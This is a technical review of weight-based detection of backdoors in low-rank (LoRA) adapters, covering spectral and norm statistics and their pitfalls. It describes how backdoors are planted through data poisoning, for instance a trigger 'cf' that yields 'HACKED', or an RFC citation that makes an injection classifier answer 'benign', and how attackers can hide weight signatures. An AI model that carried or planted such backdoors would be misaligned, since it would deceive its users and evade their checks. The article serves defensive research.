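# Singular-value and norm signatures of backdoor training in low-rank adapters

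## Low-rank adapters, backdoors and the idea of a weight signature

A low-rank adapter is a small file of trained weights that changes how a large language or image model behaves without altering the model's own weights. People use adapters to specialise a general model with little compute, and they share them on public hubs. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, puts the number on such hubs in the hundreds of thousands. Whoever trains an adapter can also give it a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern. A weight signature, if one exists, is a measurable property of the adapter's weights that separates backdoored adapters from ordinary ones. Checking for it would not require guessing the pattern or running the model.

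### The adapter update

Most of the weights in a language model sit in large matrices, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Ordinary fine-tuning changes every entry of such a matrix W. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, freezes W and learns a correction to add to it:

ΔW = (α/r)BA

If W maps d_in numbers to d_out numbers, then A has r rows and d_in columns, and B has d_out rows and r columns, where r is the rank. The constant α, fixed before training, scales the correction. The adapted model uses W + ΔW in place of W.

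A 4096 × 4096 matrix has 16,777,216 entries. At rank 16, A and B have 65,536 entries each, so the adapter stores 131,072 numbers, or 1/128 of the original. The product BA is still a 4096 × 4096 matrix, but A reduces every input to sixteen numbers and B builds the output from those. BA therefore has at most sixteen independent channels from input to output, and the singular values of ΔW are the strengths of those channels. Training normally starts with B at zero, so ΔW also starts at zero and the finished update comes entirely from training.

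One can attach such an update to many of a model's matrices. Each layer of a transformer (the standard architecture for language models) contains an attention block and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). In the attention block, the query and key projections (q and k) determine which earlier words a word draws on, the value projection (v) determines what information it takes from them, and the output projection (o) writes the result back. In the MLP, the gate and up projections expand each word's representation, the gate also controls how much of each expanded feature passes, and the down projection compresses the result.

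The person training the adapter chooses which of these seven modules to adapt. Lelle adapts all of them, with r and α both set to 16, so the scaling factor is 1. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, mostly adapt q, k, v and o in a single layer. Adapting all seven modules throughout a 28-layer model produces 196 separate updates, compared with four in the single-layer design, which cannot reveal a pattern across layers.

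### A backdoor and its measurements

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues use the example of an adapter that prints "HACKED" (the payload) whenever a prompt contains the token "cf" (the trigger). To build the backdoor, the attacker takes an ordinary set of training prompts and answers, inserts "cf" into a few of the prompts and replaces their answers with "HACKED". The poisoning rate is the share of training examples altered this way, which is 1, 3 or 5 per cent in their experiments. A rare token suits the attacker because ordinary users are unlikely to type it and set off the backdoor by accident.

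The attack success rate is the share of prompts with the trigger that produce the attacker's chosen output. If a tester adds "cf" to 200 ordinary prompts and gets "HACKED" 190 times, the rate is 95 per cent. Clean accuracy is the share of correct answers on prompts without the trigger, and a careful attacker wants it to match that of an adapter trained without a backdoor.

Lelle's experiments show that a few poisoned examples can install a backdoor without lowering clean accuracy. The adapter was trained to label a user's prompt as benign or as a prompt injection (text that tries to hijack a model's instructions). The trigger was a phrase citing an internet standard, "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", and the payload was the label for "benign", so the backdoor's output looked like an ordinary wrong answer. With no poisoned examples, the adapter had a clean accuracy of 95.7 per cent and labelled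 1.7 per cent of injections containing the trigger as benign. When Lelle added 25 poisoned examples to the 546 clean ones, clean accuracy was again 95.7 per cent, and attack success was 100 per cent.

Ten poisoned examples, however, had no measurable effect. Between those counts, the attack's success rate, averaged over three random seeds, rose from 31 per cent at 15 examples to 73 per cent at 20 and 94 per cent at 24. So an adapter trained on poisoned data does not necessarily have a backdoor, and a study that labels its adapters by training data alone may be counting some failed attacks as backdoors.

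The usual measure of how well a proposed signature separates backdoored adapters from clean ones is the AUC (area under the curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored adapter scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting as half. For example, if three backdoored adapters score 5, 7 and 9 and three clean ones score 2, 4 and 6, the backdoored adapter scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.89. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. An AUC near 0 is as informative as one near 1, but means that the backdoored adapters tend to score lower.

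Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues report the larger of AUC and 1 − AUC for single statistics, because the direction of the difference can flip from one base model to another. This is a reasonable test of whether a statistic carries any information. But a score of 0.8 doesn't show whether the statistic was higher or lower in backdoored adapters, which a defender needs to know to set a threshold.

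### Three candidate signatures

The first candidate is concentration in a few singular directions. The "cf" adapter only has to learn to detect a token and push the output towards "HACKED", and perhaps a single direction is enough for that. One singular value would then be much larger than the rest. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues build their detector around this hypothesis.

Backdoor training might also produce updates with larger norms. The norm of an update is its overall size (the Frobenius norm, for instance, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries), and an adapter that learns a secret behaviour on top of its ordinary task may have to change the model more. In principle, the norm is independent of the relative strengths of the update's channels, since doubling every entry of ΔW doubles the norm without changing those relative strengths.

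Changed placement is a property of an adapter's updates taken together. A backdoored adapter might change the MLP more and attention less, or change the later layers more, even if the total change is normal. Lelle looks for this by measuring how unevenly the norms are distributed over an adapter's modules.

This matters because the person downloading an adapter usually does not know the trigger. In Lelle's account, that person has the adapter's weights, the base model and a description of the claimed task, but not the training data. Ordinary testing will not help much, since clean accuracy looks fine. Searching for the trigger is also hard. A realistic vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows 22.5 billion two-token sequences, and Lelle's trigger is much longer than two tokens.

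Lelle found that an adapter trained on one RFC citation as its trigger also responded to other RFC citations, with a mean attack success of 96 per cent, but the figure was 17 per cent for citations of the same form to other bodies' standards. A defender who tested "official-looking references" could therefore have missed the backdoor by choosing the wrong organisation. Inspecting the weights does not require guessing the trigger, and it takes little enough computation to do for thousands of adapters.

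### Earlier searches for signatures

The phrase "spectral signature" comes from *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018), where it referred to a pattern in how a network represents its training data, not in the network's weights. The paper's method is meant to find the poisoned examples in a training set. It first trains an image classifier on the suspect data, then takes all the training images that share a label and records each one's representation, the list of numbers that a late layer of the network computes for it. Subtracting the average and applying a singular value decomposition gives the direction in which these representations vary most. The method treats images that lie far out along that direction as suspects, deletes them, and trains the network again.

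The reasoning is that a network learns to amplify whatever predicts the label, and the trigger predicts it very well, so the poisoned images drift away from the clean ones. Tran and colleagues prove that the approach works if the squared distance between the two groups' averages is at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is the poisoned share and σ² bounds the variance within each group. At a share of 5 per cent that means a gap of about 11σ, and rarer poison needs a wider one. (The condition is sufficient, not necessary.)

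In experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, adding mislabelled planes to the bird class raised the largest singular value from 1,194 to 1,613, and adding mislabelled cars to the cat class raised it from 1,017 to 1,884. In the worst case with the main network, 57 of 250 poisoned images remained after the deletion step. Even then, the trigger worked on the retrained network only 2.0 per cent of the time, against 1.2 per cent for a network trained without poisoned images.

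*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) later reported a form of poisoning in which clean and poisoned examples barely separate, and the method found no poisoned images in most of the cases tried. Researchers still use the method, and *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies it to training data for models of program code.

None of this is evidence about ΔW. Tran and colleagues decompose a matrix with one row per training example. Building it requires the poisoned training set, which someone who downloads an adapter does not have. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues cite the 2018 paper when they state that backdoors leave concentrated singular values in an adapter's weights, but the paper supports that claim by analogy at most.

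In a separate line of work, *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (Fields, Samragh and colleagues, 2021) looks for signs of a backdoor, or trojan, in the final-layer weights of image classifiers. This layer has one row of weights per class. In training, each row accumulates positive multiples of the features of its own class. Triggered images from every other class are given the target class's label, so the target row accumulates features from all of them too. If the features are never negative, as with the common ReLU activation, the average weight of that row should be unusually high. The test statistic is the gap between the largest and second-largest row averages, divided by the full range of the averages.

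For triggers in the form of small coloured polygons, this method missed 2 per cent of trojaned networks, with 3.8 per cent false alarms, which matches the paper's headline figure of 98 per cent detection. For triggers that apply a photo filter to the whole image, the paper gives conflicting miss rates at a false-alarm rate of 9 per cent, with 2 per cent in the text and 16.3 per cent in the table. An attacker could remove the signature by penalising the outlying row during training. This brought the row's average back into line, but clean accuracy fell from 97.6 to 95.8 per cent and attack success from 99.1 to 98.3 per cent. The penalty also left an unusual cluster of slightly negative weights, which a defender could look for.

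Hussain, Rabin and Alipour (2024), in *On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code*, then looked for the same shift in backdoored language models that classify program code, and did not find it. The attacks had worked, with success rates of 97 to 100 per cent on one of the two tasks. The shift was still absent when they froze everything except the classifier, which should have forced the backdoor into the weights they were inspecting. They suggest that larger models and subtler triggers weaken the shift. Another possible explanation is that the original derivation assumes non-negative features, which these models do not guarantee, and a target class that absorbs features from many others, whereas these tasks had only two classes. With two classes the 2021 statistic always equals 1, so they compared plots by eye. The study failed to replicate the effect, but under conditions that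 made it less likely to appear.

Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, looked for a few sensitive neurons. They rescaled each neuron's weights by small factors, chosen to do as much damage as possible, and found that backdoored networks broke down sooner than clean ones and tended to output the target class even without the trigger. Pruning the most sensitive neurons cut attack success by 96 percentage points on average over six attacks and lowered accuracy by about 1.5 points. The procedure needs some clean data (500 images in this case) and many runs of the model, so it is not strictly weight inspection. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues cite later analyses of parameter-space defences as a group, which found that these defences can be brittle and that attackers can hide a backdoor's structure in the weights.

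The broadest test of weight inspection on whole models came from TrojAI, a multi-year programme of the US intelligence community's research agency. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that computes norms, singular values and simpler statistics for a model's weight matrices and passes them to a trained classifier. Its AUC was 0.95 on question-answering models and 0.75 on object detectors. Results also varied within a single type of task: on malware classifiers, the AUC was 0.99 in two rounds of the competition and 0.72 in another. Performance fell as models grew, and methods transferred poorly between domains. The paper also notes that weight analysis gives a probability that a model has a backdoor but does not recover the trigger, so a flagged model needs further investigation.

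In one of the programme's side experiments, a simpler detector that worked on the raw weights sometimes did better when the researchers first subtracted the weights of a reference model. Its AUC rose from 0.90 to 0.97 on question answering and from 0.90 to 0.96 in one object-detection round. It did not change in the two reinforcement-learning rounds, and in another object-detection round the detector was close to chance either way. A LoRA adapter requires no reference model or subtraction, because ΔW is already the exact difference from the base. The drawback is that the intended task and the backdoor have to share the same few channels.

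## Computing an adapter's singular values and summarising them

An adapter file contains B and A, but the singular values of interest are those of their product. For a 4096 × 4096 update of rank 16, at least 4,080 of the 4,096 singular values are zero. The other 16 can be computed directly from B and A, which avoids nearly all the work of multiplying the two matrices and running a singular value decomposition (SVD) on the result.

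### From B and A to the singular values

The route relies on the thin QR decomposition, which splits a tall matrix into two factors. Q has the same shape as the original, and its columns have length one and are perpendicular to each other. R is a small square matrix of the coefficients that combine those columns back into the original. One decomposes B this way, then does the same to A after transposing it, since A is wide rather than tall:

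B = Q_B R_B and Aᵀ = Q_A R_A

Substituting both into the product gives

BA = Q_B (R_B R_Aᵀ) Q_Aᵀ

The part in brackets is the core matrix M, which is only r × r. The last step is an ordinary SVD of M, whose non-zero singular values are exactly those of BA. Multiplying them by α/r gives those of ΔW.

The singular values of M and BA match because the columns of Q_A and Q_B have length one and are perpendicular. Q_Aᵀ picks out the r coordinates of an input to which the adapter responds, and Q_B places the r results in the larger output space without changing their lengths or the angles between them. If M = UΣVᵀ, then BA = (Q_B U)Σ(Q_A V)ᵀ. The columns of Q_B U and Q_A V also have length one and are perpendicular, so this is an SVD of BA, and a matrix has only one set of singular values. Han, Neri and colleagues (2026) state this result as a proposition in *W2T*, a paper on predicting what an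 adapter does from its weights. The same calculation gives the singular directions of BA, which are the columns of Q_B U and Q_A V.

A small example shows the steps. Let B have rows (3, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 2), and let A have rows (0, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 0). The columns of B are perpendicular, with lengths 5 and 2, so R_B is diagonal, with entries 5 and 2. The rows of A are also perpendicular, with lengths 2 and 1, so M is diagonal, with entries 10 and 2. These are the singular values. As a check, the only non-zero entries of the 3 × 3 matrix BA are 6, 8 and 2, and their squares sum to 104, as do the squares of 10 and 2. In a real adapter the columns are not perpendicular, so M has non-zero entries off the diagonal and needs its own SVD, but at rank 16 M is only a 16 × 16 matrix.

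The QR route takes far fewer operations than a direct SVD. For a d₁ × d₂ update of rank r, with d₁ the larger dimension, *Post-Optimization Adaptive Rank Allocation for LoRA* (2026) puts the number of operations on the order of d₁d₂² for a direct SVD, d₁d₂r just to form BA, and d₁r² + d₂r² + r³ for the QR route. For a 4096 × 4096 update at rank 16, these come to about 69 billion, 268 million and 2.1 million operations, ignoring constant factors. Memory use also falls, from several gibibytes per adapter to a few tens of mebibytes, according to *A Storage-Retrieval Gap in Parametric Knowledge Graph Memory* (2026).

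The Frobenius norm takes even less computation because it needs no SVD. The squared norm of BA equals the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of (BᵀB)(AAᵀ), which is a product of two r × r matrices. Lelle computed a norm statistic over all 196 updates of an adapter in under a second on a single CPU thread.

### Measures of size and measures of shape

An adapter with 196 updates and sixteen singular values per update has 3,136 singular values in total, so studies reduce each spectrum (the list of singular values, from σ₁ down to σᵣ) to a few statistics. These measure either how large the update is or how unevenly its strength is spread over its channels. The table gives these statistics for an update with singular values (4, 1, 1, 1) and for a flat spectrum of four values of 2.18, which has the same Frobenius norm. In the entropy formula, pᵢ is σᵢ divided by the sum of all the singular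 values. The normalised norms assume a 4096 × 4096 matrix.

| Statistic | Formula | (4, 1, 1, 1) | Flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | σ₁ | 4 | 2.18 |
| Frobenius norm | √(Σσᵢ²) | 4.36 | 4.36 |
| Normalised norm | Frobenius norm / √(d_in × d_out) | 0.0011 | 0.0011 |
| Top share | σ₁ / Σσᵢ | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Energy share | σ₁² / Σσᵢ² | 0.84 | 0.25 |
| Spectral entropy | −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ | 1.15 | 1.39 |
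| Effective rank | exp(spectral entropy) | 3.2 | 4 |
| Stable rank | Σσᵢ² / σ₁² | 1.2 | 4 |
| Participation ratio | (Σσᵢ²)² / Σσᵢ⁴ | 1.4 | 4 |

The largest singular value is the largest factor by which the update can stretch any input. The normalised norm is the root-mean-square size of the update's entries, which makes modules of different shapes easier to compare. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the gate projection maps 1,536 numbers to 8,960, while the query projection maps 1,536 to 1,536. In Lelle's averages for clean adapters, the gate update's Frobenius norm is about 4.2 times the query update's, but its normalised norm is only 1.7 times as large. Most of the raw difference comes from the gate matrix having more entries.

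On a flat spectrum, the last three shape statistics in the table all equal the number of channels, but on (4, 1, 1, 1) they differ. The effective rank of 3.2 suggests that the update uses most of its four channels, whereas the stable rank of 1.2 suggests that it uses little more than one. Both are correct, and they differ because the stable rank squares the singular values before comparing them, so the leading channel counts sixteen times as much as each of the others. The effective rank uses the unsquared values, and the three weak channels make up three-sevenths of their total.

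The disagreement can reverse the order of two adapters. An update with singular values (4, 1, 1, 1) is more concentrated than one with (3, 3, 0, 0) by stable rank, but less concentrated by effective rank. Both ranks equal 2 for the second update. Top share gives the same order as stable rank (0.57 against 0.50), and entropy gives the same order as effective rank (1.15 against 0.69). So "backdoored adapters have more concentrated spectra" covers more than one hypothesis, and a study could confirm it with one of these statistics and refute it with another on the same adapters.

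Neither choice is clearly better for finding a backdoor. If inputs were equally likely to point in any direction, the energy share would be the fraction of the update's average output energy that passes through the leading channel. But a trigger is a specific input, and a weak channel could carry it.

Some of the statistics are equivalent. Stable rank is 1 divided by the energy share, and effective rank is the exponential of entropy. Used on their own, the two statistics in each pair rank adapters in the same order or in exact reverse, so high AUCs for both are only one piece of evidence. The term "participation ratio" refers to more than one formula. The version in the table uses squared singular values. Using unsquared values gives (Σσᵢ)² / Σσᵢ², which is 2.6 for the first spectrum instead of 1.4.

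Papers also differ in how they use the word "energy". In *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, the first version of their study, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) call the top share "energy concentration", although it involves no squares. In *Z-PEFT*, Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026) call the same ratio "concentration" and use "energy" for the sum of the squared singular values.

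These quantities also limit one another, so published values can be checked for consistency. A Frobenius norm cannot exceed the sum of the singular values, which equals σ₁ divided by the top share. In the first version of their study, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues give a worked example of one poisoned adapter with a largest singular value of 8.5, a top share of 0.92, a Frobenius norm of 12.3 and an entropy of 2.1. The first two figures imply a sum of 9.2, so the norm is impossible. The entropy is also impossible. The study adds four rank-16 updates together, so the spectrum has at most 64 nonzero values, and with that top share its entropy cannot exceed about 0.61. The four figures therefore cannot all describe one adapter under the paper's own definitions. This doesn't invalidate the study's other results, but the example does not show what a backdoored spectrum looks like.

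### Two meanings of kurtosis

Kurtosis measures how much a few extreme values dominate a set of numbers. It is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. Excess kurtosis is kurtosis minus 3, the value for a normal distribution.

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues compute the kurtosis of all the entries of ΔW, which number 16.8 million for a 4096 × 4096 matrix. Pitzalis and colleagues compute the excess kurtosis of the singular values, of which there are at most r. Both papers report that kurtosis is an informative feature, but their results don't corroborate each other because the two quantities can vary independently.

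The singular values do not determine the kurtosis of the entries. Take an update with a single non-zero singular value, equal to 1. If its input and output directions each lie along one coordinate, the matrix has one non-zero entry and its kurtosis is about 16.8 million. If both directions spread evenly over all coordinates, with half of the signs negative, every entry has the same magnitude and the kurtosis is 1, the lowest value it can take. Every statistic in the table is identical for the two updates. High kurtosis therefore points to an update that affects particular coordinates strongly, which is different from having few channels. Kurtosis also takes more computation, because in practice one has to form ΔW, though this can be done a block of rows at a time.

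Kurtosis of the singular values can fail to measure concentration. When one value is larger than the rest and the rest are equal, kurtosis depends only on how many values there are. The excess kurtosis is −0.67 for both (4, 1, 1, 1) and (100, 1, 1, 1), but it is 11.1 if there are sixteen values instead of four. Some programs may pad spectra with zeros to a common length, which also changes the result. Adding four zeros to (4, 1, 1, 1) raises the excess kurtosis from −0.67 to 1.7. For a perfectly flat spectrum, kurtosis is undefined because the variance is zero. Real spectra are less regular than these examples, but it is still unsafe to compare kurtosis between ranks, or between programs that treat zeros differently.

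### What moves a statistic without changing the behaviour

An adapter affects the model only through ΔW. But a statistic can change when ΔW doesn't, or differ between two adapters for reasons unrelated to what they do.

One cause is the scaling factor. *SDS-LoRA* (2026) writes the update as sBA, where s is a constant (α/r in the usual recipe), but Lelle computes statistics from BA, as do Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues. Leaving out s divides the largest singular value and both norms by s. It doesn't affect top share, energy share, entropy, the three rank-like measures or either kind of kurtosis, since these depend only on relative sizes. The omission is harmless when every adapter in a comparison has the same s, but not on a public hub, where α and r vary. Someone could also halve the norm of BA without changing the adapter's behaviour, by halving every entry of B and doubling α in the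 configuration file.

Rank also affects the shape statistics. A flat spectrum has a top share of 0.125 at rank 8 and 0.031 at rank 32, and its entropy rises from 2.08 to 3.47. Dividing entropy by ln r puts it on a scale from 0 to 1 at any rank, but this corrects only for the higher maximum entropy at higher rank. Training may not use the extra channels as evenly as the first few, so normalised entropy can still differ between ranks on the same task.

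Lelle's results at other ranks show both problems. Lelle used rank-16 adapters to set a threshold on the standard deviation of the normalised norms across modules, then applied it to six rank-8 and six rank-32 adapters. Three adapters in each group were poisoned. The threshold flagged none of the rank-8 adapters and all of the rank-32 ones, because the statistic rose with rank, from about 0.8 × 10⁻⁴ at rank 8 to 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ at rank 32.

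Those figures come from BA, however. Lelle describes the experiment as changing only the rank, and if α therefore stayed at 16, the scaling factor was 2 at rank 8 and 0.5 at rank 32. The figures for the updates applied to the model would then be about 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ at rank 8 and 0.65 × 10⁻⁴ at rank 32, reversing the order. The threshold would have failed either way, but a reader who took the published figures as sizes of ΔW would conclude that higher rank had produced larger changes to the model.

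The split between B and A is arbitrary. For any invertible r × r matrix G, replacing B with BG and A with G⁻¹A leaves the product unchanged, so the singular values of ΔW and every statistic in the table stay the same. Statistics of B or A alone can change almost without limit. For example, choosing G as the inverse of R_B turns B into Q_B, whose singular values all equal 1. This removes any apparent concentration in B's singular values without changing the adapter's behaviour.

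Doubling B and halving A leaves their product unchanged but raises one of Lelle's measures, the logarithm of the ratio of B's Frobenius norm to A's, by ln 4, or about 1.39. Ordinary software can change this measure too. *CSULoRA* (2026), a method that edits adapters to make them safer, finishes by decomposing the edited update as UΣVᵀ and storing UΣ^½ as B and Σ^½Vᵀ as A. The two factors then have equal norms, so the measure is zero whatever it was before. The ratio may still reflect something about training among adapters that one person trained with one program, since B starts at zero and A does not, but it is weak evidence about a file of unknown history.

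Han and colleagues provide some evidence that the ambiguity matters in practice. They tried to predict which facial attributes were present in the training images of image-model adapters. Three neural networks that read B and A directly had AUCs between 0.49 and 0.61. Two methods that account for the arbitrary split both had an AUC of 0.90. One was their own, which starts with the QR reduction. The methods also differ in other ways, so the split may not explain the whole gap. Accounting for the split was not enough on adapters trained to recognise emotions in text, where their own method had an AUC of only 0.61 and the other was no better than chance, at 0.48.

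### Combining the matrices of an adapter

All of these statistics describe one matrix, and an adapter may have 196. Studies differ in how they get from one to the other.

The simplest choice is to keep each projection separate. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues do this in the revised version of their study, computing five statistics for each of the four attention projections in one layer, or twenty numbers per adapter. This preserves differences between projections, such as value and output, but can still hide a change in a single attention head, one of the parallel units that make up an attention block. If a projection has 32 heads and each contributes equally to the squared norm, one head accounts for about 3 per cent of it, so an unusual spectrum in that head barely changes the total.

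Pitzalis and colleagues compute a separate spectrum for every attention head. Each head corresponds to a block of output rows in the query and value projections, so they take the matching rows of B, multiply them by the whole of A, and apply the QR reduction to that smaller product. Each head yields sixteen numbers: its eight largest singular values and eight summary statistics. For Llama-2 7B, with 32 layers of 32 heads, doing this for the query projection, the value projection and their sum gives 49,152 numbers per adapter. One of their experiments has only 850 adapters for training the detector, so overfitting is a concern.

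Splitting by head also loses information about whether the heads respond to the same input directions. Suppose every head's update has a single channel. The full projection has one channel if all the heads respond to the same input direction, but many if each responds to a different one. The separate spectra look the same in both cases. MLP modules have no heads, so the method does not carry over to them directly.

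Another option is to add the projections before decomposing them, as Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues did in their first version:

ΔW = ΔW_q + ΔW_k + ΔW_v + ΔW_o

The QR reduction still works for the sum of several updates if the B matrices are placed side by side and the A matrices are stacked, though the core matrix grows to 64 × 64 for four rank-16 updates. But the sum doesn't correspond to anything the model computes. Row 10 of the query update and row 10 of the value update feed different parts of the attention calculation, and no step in the model adds them. Two large updates with opposite signs would cancel in the sum. The other updates can also mask a concentrated one. If one projection has the spectrum (4, 1, 1, 1), the other three have flat spectra with the same norm, and all of their directions are perpendicular, then the top share falls from 0.57 in the first projection to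 0.12 in the sum.

Pitzalis and colleagues add the query and value updates only when their dimensions are compatible. In many recent models, including the Llama 3.2 family that Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used, the key and value projections have fewer outputs than the query projection. The query and value updates therefore have different shapes and can't be added without a further convention, such as padding.

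Computing a statistic for each matrix and then averaging over the whole adapter avoids mixing unrelated rows, but it dilutes local changes. If the top share of one update out of 196 jumps from 0.2 to 0.9, the average rises by less than 0.004. An average of shape statistics also gives a module that training barely changed the same weight as the one it changed most. In a secondary analysis of 2,104 adapters, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues averaged their five statistics over all of an adapter's matrices and found that the main difference was between model families rather than between clean and poisoned adapters.

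Besides the mean, Lelle computes the maximum, minimum and standard deviation across modules, and separate averages for attention and MLP modules. The maximum can reveal a change in a single module, but it can also come from one noisy module. The standard deviation responds to uneven changes, but it is already high in clean adapters because their modules differ considerably. In Lelle's clean group, the average normalised norm was 2.85 × 10⁻⁴ for gate projections and 1.64 × 10⁻⁴ for query projections. Increasing every update by 3 per cent would also raise the standard deviation by 3 per cent, so a higher value does not by itself show that the backdoor is in particular modules.

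## Why a trigger might concentrate an update, and why it might not

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues expected backdoored adapters to have more concentrated spectra, and they report that this is the case. The way gradients combine during training gives their hypothesis some support. But the finished spectrum also depends on what the ordinary task contributes to the update, and on how the backdoor's contribution aligns with the task's.

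### The gradient argument

A linear layer multiplies its input x by W. For a single token, the gradient of the loss with respect to W is δxᵀ, where δ is the output error (the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output). Each entry of δxᵀ is one number from δ times one number from x. A matrix of this form is called an outer product, and it has only one channel. The gradient for a batch is the sum of these outer products over its tokens.

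In the last layer, which scores every token in the vocabulary, δ equals the predicted probabilities minus a vector with a 1 at the correct token. Before training, the model gives "HACKED" almost no probability, so δ is close to −1 at that token for every poisoned example. The inputs also share a component if earlier layers have carried information about "cf" to the position where the answer begins. In a sum over N poisoned examples, the product of the shared parts grows in proportion to N (25-fold for 25 examples), while the parts that vary independently grow roughly as √N (5-fold). Ordinary examples have different answers and different inputs, so they reinforce one another less.

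The argument survives the move to LoRA, at least for the first step. If G is the gradient with respect to the full matrix and s is the scaling factor, then B receives the gradient sGAᵀ and A receives sBᵀG. B starts at zero, so only B moves at first. One step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η gives

ΔW = −ηs²GAᵀA

If G = δxᵀ, this update still has one channel. Its output direction is δ, but its input direction is AᵀAx, which is x mapped into the span of A's r random rows.

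A second argument for concentration does not depend on training at all. Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, derive the smallest change to one layer that gives a network new outputs on some inputs and preserves its outputs on others:

ΔW* = DZ⁺

The columns of Z are the layer's inputs, and Z⁺ is the pseudoinverse of Z. The columns of D are the required changes to the layer's outputs, which are zero for inputs whose outputs should stay the same. The derivation assumes that one can work backwards from the desired final output to the layer output that would produce it. The rank of ΔW* can't exceed the number of altered inputs or the rank of Z.

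That cap is of little use for an adapter, since even 25 altered inputs allow more channels than a rank-16 update has. If all the triggered inputs need the same change d, then every non-zero column of D is d, and ΔW* has exactly one channel. But it is doubtful that they all need the same change. To make the model print "HACKED" instead of a recipe or a poem, the update may have to cancel a different answer in each case as well as add the payload. Training is also not guaranteed to find the smallest change.

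### What poisoned gradients look like

The most direct measurements, in *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), are evidence against concentration. GradSentry is a method for removing poisoned examples from a dataset before fine-tuning. For each training example, it computes the gradient of the last layer's weights, keeps an eighth of the rows and an eighth of the columns, and finds the 16 largest singular values. It then computes the normalised entropy of those values and discards examples whose entropy is above a threshold.

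Poisoned examples had higher entropy than clean ones, so their gradients were less concentrated. In the main experiments, Zhao and colleagues poisoned 10 per cent of the training data for Llama-2 7B, using four question-answering datasets and four kinds of trigger. The method detected every poisoned example in all sixteen combinations. At least 95 per cent of the examples it discarded were poisoned on three datasets, but only 54 to 58 per cent were on the fourth, WebQA. Six other language models showed the same difference in entropy.

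Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the need for a poisoned example to preserve the ordinary task and also teach the trigger, which spreads its gradient over more directions. The length of the payload may be a simpler explanation. All the attacks appended to the correct answer the same invitation to click a malicious link for more information. This made a short answer much longer, with many different target tokens, and each token that counts towards the loss contributes one outer product to the gradient.

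Two of their results fit this reading. The method worked about equally well whether the trigger was a rare token or a biblical writing style, which suggests that the trigger mattered little. They also tried to disguise the poisoned examples by padding the prompts and keeping part of the correct answer before the payload, but the method still caught all of them. They attribute this to the malicious suffix, which they say dominates the spectrum. But the payload never varied, so the experiments can't separate the effect of a backdoor from the effect of a longer answer.

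High entropy in each gradient is also compatible with the argument from shared directions. Suppose a payload of twelve tokens produces twelve equally strong directions. Fifty examples with this payload reinforce all twelve, so the spectrum of their summed gradient is as flat as that of each example. The backdoor would still stand out from the task, but as a group of channels. A single dominant channel is a more natural prediction for a one-word payload like "HACKED" or for a class label.

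The entropy signal was also much weaker in the weights that an adapter trains. Zhao and colleagues repeated the test on other matrices and scored each with F1, which combines the share of poisoned examples caught with the share of discarded examples that were poisoned. With the best threshold, F1 was 99.9 per cent for the last layer's weights. In the final transformer layer, it was 98.9 per cent for the frozen query projection but 39.1 per cent for the adapter's B matrix attached to that projection. The best of the six B matrices they tested reached 66.6 per cent. Discarding every example would have scored 18.2 per cent. The adapters had rank 4, so the gradient of B had at most four non-zero singular values, and its entropy could vary only within a narrow range.

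### Adding one direction to a task update

Even a backdoor gradient with a single channel need not make the finished update more concentrated. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the task alone produces an update with singular values (3, 2, 1), so the top share is 3/6 = 0.5. The backdoor then adds one channel of strength 1.5. Its effect on the top share depends on its direction.

| Added channel of strength 1.5 | Singular values | Top share | Entropy | Frobenius norm |
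|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3, 2, 1 | 0.50 | 1.01 | 3.74 |
| New input and output directions | 3, 2, 1.5, 1 | 0.40 | 1.31 | 4.03 |
| New input, output of the task's top channel | 3.35, 2, 1 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 4.03 |
| Same as the task's top channel | 4.5, 2, 1 | 0.60 | 0.93 | 5.02 |
| Same as the task's second channel | 3.5, 3, 1 | 0.47 | 0.99 | 4.72 |
| Opposite to the task's top channel | 2, 1.5, 1 | 0.44 | 1.06 | 2.69 |

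"New" here means perpendicular to all of the task's directions. A backdoor that is new in both senses adds a channel without changing the task's channels, so the update becomes less concentrated. If the backdoor coincides with the task's top channel, the two strengths add and concentration rises. If it coincides with the second channel, top share and entropy both fall, and the lower top share indicates less concentration while the lower entropy indicates more.

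A perpendicular backdoor can still raise the top share if it is strong enough. Let s₁ be the task's largest singular value, S the sum of its singular values, and b the strength of the backdoor. As long as b is below s₁, the new top share is s₁/(S + b), which is lower than before. Above s₁, the backdoor is itself the top channel, and its share exceeds the old one when

b/(S + b) > s₁/S

Rearranging gives

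b > s₁S/(S − s₁)

For (3, 2, 1), the threshold is 3 × 6/3 = 6, twice the task's strongest channel. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by S gives a threshold of s₁/(1 − t), where t is the task's own top share. For a flat task update with sixteen equal singular values, the threshold is 7 per cent above each of them, but for a task with a top share of 0.9 it is ten times s₁. The same backdoor could therefore raise the top share on a varied task and lower it on a narrow one.

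The threshold is different for other statistics. The energy share uses the same formula with squared singular values, and in this example it rises once b exceeds 5.0. Entropy doesn't fall below its original value until b reaches about 10.8. A backdoor of strength 8 would therefore make the update look more concentrated by top share and energy share, but less concentrated by entropy.

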